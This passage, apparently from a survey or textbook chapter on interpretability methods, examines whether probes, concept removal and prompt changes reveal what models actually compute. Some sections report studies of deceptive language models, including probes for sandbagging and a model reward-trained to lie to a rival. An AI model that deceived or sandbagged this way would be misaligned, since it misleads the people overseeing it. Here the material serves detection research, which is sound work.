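Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues train each vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They used this test to reject a high score for the concept "dotted" in zebras. In widely used image classifiers, the accepted results linked red to fire engines and, more troublingly, the concept "female" to aprons.

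Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was approximately known. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different rates of wrong captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture rather than the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, while for cucumbers the reliance varied, and the TCAV scores closely matched both results. Fifty people who saw heatmaps from two of these networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

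The researchers kept the object out of the caption vectors by scrambling the rest of the picture. A tester with only ordinary photographs can't separate the cues so easily. Suppose a network's score for "waterbird" is just *a*, the background reading. Its gradient is 0 for *b* and 1 for *a*, so its dot product with the vector (2, 1.8) is positive for every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 100%, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the network responds to the bird. The significance test would not help, because every repetition uses the same photographs of waterbirds. The TCAV score also counts only the sign of each product, so a network that barely responds to the background can get the same score as one that depends on it.

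### What the probe itself has learned

A powerful enough probe might learn a task from its training labels instead of revealing what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with labels that have no meaning. Their real task was to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is

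$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is not evidence that it detects the grammar better. In a comparison of ELMo's layers, the first gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second was more selective by 5.4 points, possibly because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

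*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is unlike language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it seem the least selective probe, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

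A control task also doesn't test for proxies. A probe with one weight for the bird and one for the background could not memorise random labels for 1,000 photographs, so it would be highly selective even if it used only the background. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but they may instead encode a property correlated with it.

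A tester who can name the proxy can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they used more than position.

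#### Why a probe uses a proxy it doesn't need

A probe may use the background even if the bird reading alone gives the right answer every time. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a probe that maximises its margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training example. Logistic regression, the method described above, approaches the maximum-margin solution if the two sets are separable and training continues long enough without a penalty on large weights.

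Suppose *b* is 3 for a clear waterbird and 1 for a blurred one, with the opposite signs for landbirds, and that every blurred bird in the training data is on its usual background.

| Training photograph | Bird reading *b* | Background reading *a* | Distance using *b* only | Distance using (*b* + *a*)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear waterbird on land | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
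| Clear waterbird on water | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 |

Both rules classify every photograph correctly, but training favours the second, which gives the background as much weight as the bird, because its margin is larger (1.41 instead of 1). This rule gives a negative score to a new photograph of a very blurred waterbird on land (*b* = 0.8, *a* = −1) and so misclassifies it as "landbird".

Kumar and colleagues propose a measure of this fault. It compares the probe with a clean one, trained on data in which the correlated property never varies, such as photographs taken only on land:

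$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{probe's accuracy on the exceptions}}{\text{clean probe's accuracy on the exceptions}}\,\right|.$$

If the probe classifies 60% of the exceptions correctly and the clean probe 90%, the score is 0.33. As with worst-group accuracy, the tester has to know the proxy and have labels for it.

#### Vectors built for the wrong feature

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such correlated features. Using a ResNet-50 and 148 concepts, such as horses and buildings, they trained an ordinary probe for each concept on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. They then collected 50 pictures that the probe had wrongly accepted as containing the concept, and trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other pictures without the concept. None of the second probe's training pictures were therefore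 labelled as containing the concept.

The ordinary probes recognised the real concepts with an average accuracy of 81%, and the deliberately wrong probes with 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the wrong probes scored 24 points above chance, compared with 31 for the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

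The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The experiment shows that accuracy can't guarantee that a concept vector represents the intended concept, but it leaves unclear how much of the overlap is spurious. A picture wrongly classified as a horse may show a stable, but it may also show a donkey, which shares much of a horse's shape, so some of the overlap could come from the concept itself. The small training sets also matter because they had far more activations than pictures. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable in training, so many different directions would have fitted equally well.

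### Finding truth without labels

Developers would like a probe for truth in language models, because a model can produce a false statement even when its activations contain the correct answer. Labelling data for such a probe is particularly difficult because people may not know the answers to the questions that matter most. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which uses a logical property of truth instead of labels.

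The input is a set of yes-or-no questions, each written out once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". For "Are cats mammals?", the first version is true and the second false. The method records the activations for both, then subtracts the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version and does the same for the "no" versions. This is meant to remove the difference in wording. It then trains a linear probe to give probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ that the two versions of question *i* are true, by minimising

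$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min(p_i^+,\, p_i^-)^2\Big).$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes outputs where neither probability is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

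CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets. The models' own outputs, adjusted to give each answer equally often, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also did well when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each new one. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS sorts answers into two groups without identifying which is "true", so for these results the researchers used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy.

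Other features can satisfy the same condition. Suppose a probe gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ whenever a question mentions an animal, and the reverse otherwise. Its probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so its loss is zero. But it gives "yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible loss in this way.

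The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from such a property. Which one training finds depends on which is easier to read from the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference, the wording, and then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. This may not hold for every dataset.

### Truth probes on new tasks

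A tester with labeled data can train a separate truth probe on each dataset and compare the probes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether a language model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but usually did much worse on other tasks. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair for the two general-knowledge sets exceeded 0.7.

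Most pairs of probes restricted to a few activations shared less than 15% of them. Neither training on all the other tasks together nor looking for a weighted sum of the other tasks' directions solved the problem.

Calling the directions "orthogonal" overstates the result. The activations had 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.4 would still be substantial overlap. Similarity also predicted transfer only moderately, accounting for 35% of the variation. These results could mean that the model represents correctness differently for each task, or that each probe learned a proxy that works only in its own dataset, such as how familiar a subject is or how long a sum is.

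*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides some support for the second explanation in a related task. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was either honest or deceptive, then tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.606, but a probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, so the activations contained the information and the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

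The researchers then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions in which they varied most, and used labelled sandbagging examples to search for a subset that transferred to sandbagging. A probe trained on role-play but restricted to about 14 of these components scored 0.832. When a language model chose the components from descriptions, without any sandbagging data, the probe scored only 0.662. Without examples from the new task, the direction that transfers is therefore still difficult to find, at least for this one model.

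### Lies in role-play

A probe trained to detect lies may instead respond to something that accompanies lying in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for this problem, one of them in two versions. They told three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

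In the first test, each false answer came after an instruction to play a character and each true answer came after the ordinary assistant's instruction, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the instruction alone. The second test therefore put both answers after the same role-play instruction. In a third test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, when the model was told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, its reply was either "(13)" or "[11]".

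The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
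| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

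Most of the earlier probes did well in the first test, but when truth conflicted with the formatting rule, eight of the nine versions mostly ranked false answers above truthful ones. The ninth scored 0.956 in that conflict test but only 0.196 in the first, so it was no better as a lie detector. In ordinary training data, a truthful answer usually also follows the instruction. The results suggest that the probes had learned instruction-following as a proxy for truth.

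To break the link, von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which following the instruction meant giving the wrong answer. The resulting probe had the highest AUROC in all three columns. Its perfect score on the formatting test is weak evidence because they designed its training data to remove that proxy. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is more informative. Other proxies probably remain. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two other proxy tests, but only 0.171 on role-play with the same instruction.

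### When the prescribed answer is always true

A calculation with single bits shows why ordinary validation misses this fault. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a language model receives a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
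| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a tester trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model behaves honestly. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are then identical in every example. Training a probe for either would use the same activations and labels, so it would produce the same probe. A perfect score on new ally conversations wouldn't show which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

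Only the rival rows can decide. A probe that reads the secret bit ranks them perfectly and has an AUROC of 1 for truth. A probe that reads the prescribed answer ranks them backwards and has an AUROC of 0. Because the two labels are always opposite on these rows, the AUROCs of any one probe satisfy

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A truth probe that scores far below chance on a deceptive model may be reading the prescribed answer. The score alone does not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

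Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. The model answered with one of two letters, whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe could not identify the truth from the letter alone. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs. Training the probe on both ally and rival conversations, labelled with the secret bit, raised this to 1.000 in all three runs.

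The successful probe must be using information about the secret bit beyond the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. A higher prescribed answer must raise the probe's score when the speaker is an ally and lower it when the speaker is a rival. A linear probe can't do both with those two inputs alone, because it has only one weight for the prescribed answer.

The aliasing doesn't always lead to a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the probes trained on their ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Two probes for the same model can also differ. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one system prompt. One was trained on ally conversations under that prompt, and the other under a different prompt. Both were right on every held-out ally conversation, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on the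 same rival conversations.

The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More fundamentally, the prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out.

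In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model in this version deceived reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed.

Being able to read the bit perfectly also does not show that the model uses it. Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model while it answered rivals. At the layers and strengths tested, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

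## Removing a concept from a model and watching what changes

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, an experimenter can remove that information from the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Pfungst did something similar when he put blinders on the horse Clever Hans. But removing one piece of information often damages others, so the experimenter also has to work out which loss caused the change.

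### Projecting out a direction

The basic tool is a projection. If *u* is a direction of length 1 and *z* holds the activations, then

$$z' = z - (u \cdot z)\,u$$

subtracts the part of *z* that lies along *u* and leaves everything perpendicular to *u* as it was. A probe that reads only *u* then gives the same output for every input.

The invented network computes a bird reading *b* and a background reading *a*. In this example, its answer depends only on *b*, but an experimenter who doesn't know this wants to remove the background. Removing the correct direction, (0, 1), changes the activations from (*b*, *a*) to (*b*, 0) and leaves every answer the same, so the test correctly shows that the network ignores the background.

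But the experimenter has to find the direction with a probe. If birds and backgrounds are correlated in the probe's training data, the direction it finds may point partly along the bird direction, as Kumar and colleagues proved. Suppose the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Before (*b*, *a*) | Part along the probe's direction | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
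| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −0.2 | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | (−1.12, 0.84) |

The new bird reading is 0.64*b* − 0.48*a*, so the network now depends on the background, which it used to ignore. For a blurred waterbird on water, with *b* = 0.3, the reading falls from 0.3 to about −0.29 and the answer changes to "landbird". Accuracy drops, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network had been using the background.

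Kumar and colleagues describe the same failure with profession as the concept and gender as the proxy, and prove that later projections can't repair the damage. They also tested classifiers that did not use the unwanted property, and found that trying to remove it either made the classifiers start using it or lowered their accuracy.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Even a well-chosen projection usually leaves something behind, because other directions carry some of the same information. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step. They train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, project the activations onto its nullspace (the set of activations for which the classifier's output is zero), train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until no linear classifier does better than guessing. The result is a single matrix,

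$$P = P_m \cdots P_1 P_0,$$

where $P_i$ removes whatever classifier *i* relied on. They call the method iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

The first test of INLP used word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Before removal, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds. INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use, so the later layers of a network, which are not linear, may still use what remains.

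Removing the concept also lowers accuracy more when the concept and the proxy are closely correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise happy and sad tweets by writers of two varieties of English. When the variety was unrelated to the sentiment, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. In that case, it also reduced the gap between the groups in how often the classifier recognised a sentiment, from 45 points to 15.

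Kumar and colleagues prove that each new projection shrinks the activations, so repeating the projection enough times can also destroy all the information in them. *Shielded Representations* (2023) avoids losing dimensions by using the gradients of a non-linear probe.

### Comparing the loss with random damage

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) turned INLP into a test of what information a model uses. If a language model predicts words less well after INLP removes information about grammar, it presumably used that information. Removing any directions might make predictions worse, so the experimenter also removes the same number of random directions and compares how much prediction worsens in each case.

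Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They compared INLP with mean projection, which removes one direction per category. That direction is the difference between the category's average activations and the average of the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words that were visible in its input, which was 94.1% before any removal.

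| Information removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean projection | Random control for mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In two of the three cases, random removal did more harm than INLP, so the drop in performance after INLP was not evidence that BERT used the grammar. The likely reason is that INLP removes so many directions. It applied 765 projections for the detailed parts of speech, and the standard BERT model's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing. Mean projection removed 45 directions and did more harm than random removal in all three cases. So did LEACE, which is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about the property.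 *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the remaining information less.

However, removing random directions is a weak control for mean projection. A random direction in a large space accounts for little of the variation between inputs, and removing 12 of them hardly changed BERT's accuracy. The difference between two category averages accounts for much more, so removing it may reduce accuracy more even if the model doesn't use the category. A stricter control would be to remove an unrelated property that accounts for as much variation.

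Setting a component to zero can produce unnatural activations, as Kumar and Ahuja objected. Replacing it with its average over many inputs often disturbs the model less, but can still produce combinations of activations that no real input would.

Another intervention, activation patching, copies a component from one input's activations into another's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removal tests whether information is necessary for a behaviour, while patching tests whether it is sufficient. If copying the background component from a water scene makes the network classify a landbird as a waterbird, that component is enough to change the answer for that picture.

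### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

All these projections need labels for the property to be removed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidate directions without them. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each set of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $v_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the approximation error. Training penalises both this error and the total activity, so most features are inactive on any one input. A person can guess a feature's meaning by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

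Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a proxy without having to name it in advance. Their procedure, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), first estimates how much each feature contributes to a classifier's answers. A person then inspects the most important features and decides which are irrelevant to the task, and the researchers set those to zero. They can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

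They tested it on biographies. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifier was based on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers inspected 67 features and judged 55 to be irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier chose the profession that went with the person's gender in training, so 50% means its answers were unrelated to gender.

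| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

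The retraining result is especially informative because the data still contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could have gone back to using gender if enough information about it had remained. Removing individual neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers used gender labels to choose them. They could not choose neurons by human judgement because almost none were interpretable.

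#### What later work found

The test was easier than it looks. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later forum post, separates the 55 features by where they occur in the model. Ten come directly after the embedding layer, which turns each word into numbers separately, so they can reflect only single words, such as "she". Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst-performing group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

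Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies also worked. With these words removed, a classifier trained on the first layer's activations reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group. On the fourth layer, which Marks and colleagues had used, deletion gave 86.5%, so how it compares with SHIFT depends on the layer. The post concludes that the dataset was too simple to validate SHIFT, not that SHIFT is bad.

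To delete words, the developer must already know that gender is the proxy, whereas SHIFT can reveal it. But the experiment can't show whether SHIFT would work for a proxy that isn't apparent from individual words, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

Researchers also turned SHIFT into a test of the autoencoders themselves. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the choice of features, and *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, includes the resulting score:

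$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced training}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

A score of 0 means removal recovered none of the accuracy lost to the proxy, and a score of 1 means it recovered all of it. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Chanin (2026) audited this score in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that nobody should use it to evaluate SAEs. When the procedure removed 500 features, SAEs scored worse the more they were trained. When it removed only ten, this still happened for two of four SAEs. On artificial data with known features, the score was negatively correlated with an SAE's true quality when the procedure removed many features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses the score.

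The audit is evidence against the score, not against SHIFT with a human judge. SHIFT's main advantage is that nobody has to name the proxy first, and the automated version loses this when it selects features with a probe trained on the proxy's labels, as it often does.

### Removing directions during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), a 2025 method, removes unwanted directions while a model learns a new task. Its developers look for candidate directions among SAE features or principal components, using only the training data or the trained model's replies to general prompts. A person decides which candidates are undesirable, and the developers then retrain the model with those directions projected out at every step.

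In the toy network, removing the background reading during training would leave only the bird reading to reduce the error. This can work even when the proxy predicts every training label. The developers tested such cases with two kinds of multiple-choice task. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun and ignore a link between gender and profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. In both tasks, the correlation held in every training example, and the developers reversed it in the test.

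Ordinary training led to the wrong generalisation in the pronoun task and most of the double questions. With CAFT, accuracy rose from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and SAE features worked better than principal components. CAFT failed when the two questions concerned pronouns and subject-verb agreement, because the developers could not find features that separated these related parts of grammar.

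CAFT has also been tested on models trained to write insecure code, which often begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. Removing principal components associated with concepts such as crime or violence made these answers about 18 times rarer in a Qwen model and 6 times rarer in a Mistral model, while both could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not explain the improvement, and removing random components helped less.

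CAFT's developers warn that the removed directions may be "leaky", meaning that the model finds another way to represent the unwanted concept. Even if the removal were perfect, the model might learn a different, unanticipated proxy instead of the intended rule. Anyone using CAFT therefore still has to run conflict tests on the resulting model. Success with CAFT also doesn't show which rule the original model was using.

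### Scoring neurons for the proxy

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for the proxy in individual neurons. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the training set had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. For each neuron in a network's last layer before the answer, the researchers computed a heatmap, kept its strongest region, and measured how much of that region overlapped with the patch:

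$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\text{area of neuron } i\text{'s region that lies on the patch in picture } j}{\text{area of neuron } i\text{'s region in picture } j}.$$

In a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, only from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised that accuracy to 71%, although the average neuron score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The network became more robust by combining its neurons differently, while keeping those that respond to the patch. A high score therefore shows where a neuron responds, but a developer can't use the average score to judge how much the network depends on the proxy.

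The score also has the same weakness as heatmaps. One neuron scored low because its region barely overlapped with the patch, though it seemed to respond to the patch's edge. In a vision transformer, which combines information from the whole picture at every layer, hardly any neurons stood out.

#### When another pathway takes over

Le and colleagues also searched for larger components by removing connections from the trained network. They kept the weights fixed and used training data with one group left out to choose which connections to retain. When they left out harmless lesions without a patch, accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%. Accuracy on harmless lesions with a patch remained at 99%. They explain that the network could recognise these from either the lesion or the patch.

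This kind of redundancy can hide what a network depends on. If a network answers "harmless" whenever either cue is present, removing the patch changes nothing in pictures where the lesion is clear, and removing the lesion information changes nothing in pictures with a patch. An experimenter who removed only one cue at a time would conclude that the network used neither. Removing both cues, or removing the patch information from pictures where the lesion is unclear, would reveal the dependence.

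However, the experiment doesn't cleanly identify the components. When harmless lesions without a patch were left out, every remaining harmless lesion had a patch and no malignant one did. The search may therefore have favoured connections that use a missing patch as a sign of cancer, which would also explain some of the fall to 18%. When harmless lesions with a patch were left out instead, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, so the removed connections had carried more than information about the patch.

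### Directions that don't mean what their labels say

A feature can correlate strongly with a concept without affecting the model's behaviour. A 2026 post on an online forum describes an experiment with a Gemma model trained to adopt personalities specified by numbers in the prompt, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. Some SAE features had correlations of around 0.9 with the number and looked like controls for the model's personality, but strengthening or weakening them had little reliable effect.

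The author then subtracted the average activations for calm prompts from those for anxious ones. Adding this difference did change how neurotic the replies were. Of the 32 SAE features most closely aligned with the difference, 11 were among those that distinguished anxious from calm text, and none were among those that tracked the number. The author concluded that one set of features detected the number and another contributed to the behaviour.

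The result is preliminary, and one of its controls suggests a simpler explanation. Across 90 replies, the number in the prompt had almost no correlation with the neuroticism of the reply (−0.015). Since the replies did not track the number, features that encode it could hardly have controlled the behaviour. The features that detect a concept and those that control the behaviour can also overlap. For refusals of harmful requests, 13 of the 32 features most aligned with the effective direction were also among those that detected such requests. The experiment still shows why a failed ablation is weak evidence that a model ignores a concept, because the experimenter may have removed a feature that encodes the label without controlling the behaviour.

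A successful ablation can also mislead. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used mean projection to remove information about broad parts of speech, BERT's accuracy fell by about 68 percentage points on determiners, such as "the", and not at all on verbs. BERT may rely on part of speech mainly for such words, or the projection may have removed information about the word itself, since there are so few common determiners that knowing a word is a determiner almost identifies it. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could remove information that separates individual determiners but not parts of speech, and see whether accuracy falls as far.

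## Changing the instruction to see whether a model follows it

Unlike an image classifier, whose training fixes its task, a language model that follows instructions gets its task from each prompt, so the intended concept is the instruction itself. *Instruction tuning* teaches language models to respond to instructions by training them on pairs of instructions and suitable responses. Models do much better on new tasks afterwards. This may be because they read the instruction and carry it out, but they may instead recognise a familiar task from the rest of the prompt, or have learned only what answers usually look like.

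Suppose a prompt contains a film review and asks whether the review is positive or negative. A model that ignored the question could still answer correctly, because that is what people usually ask about film reviews. To find out whether the model is following the instruction, a tester has to change the instruction and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

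In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompt templates for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some templates asked the right question, such as whether we are "justified in saying" the second sentence given the first. Misleading templates asked a different question, such as whether the text was grammatical. Irrelevant templates added an unrelated remark, for example about boiling bonito flakes. They scored every reply as an answer to the inference question, whatever the prompt asked.

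In most of the experiments, the models first received between 4 and 256 labelled examples. All of them, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, learned just as fast with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. But a model could work out the task from the labelled examples alone.

The results without examples are more informative. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind, so it did not ignore its prompts altogether.

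The answer format had a larger effect. Using "no" for "follows" and "yes" for "does not follow" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, by 22.2 points after 32 examples. A version of T0 learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper question with the answers "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly without a useful instruction. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this on crowdworkers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. For the misleading prompts, they chose sentences for which the task in the prompt and the inference task had opposite answers. For example, they told crowdworkers that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, then asked whether many of the same words appeared in "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but the answer to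 the inference question is no, because the second sentence does not follow from the first.

People mostly answered the question in the prompt. The instruction-tuned models T0++ and Flan-T5 mostly answered the inference question. GPT-3.5 did so less often, and GPT-4 answered more like people did, although its results varied a lot between prompts.

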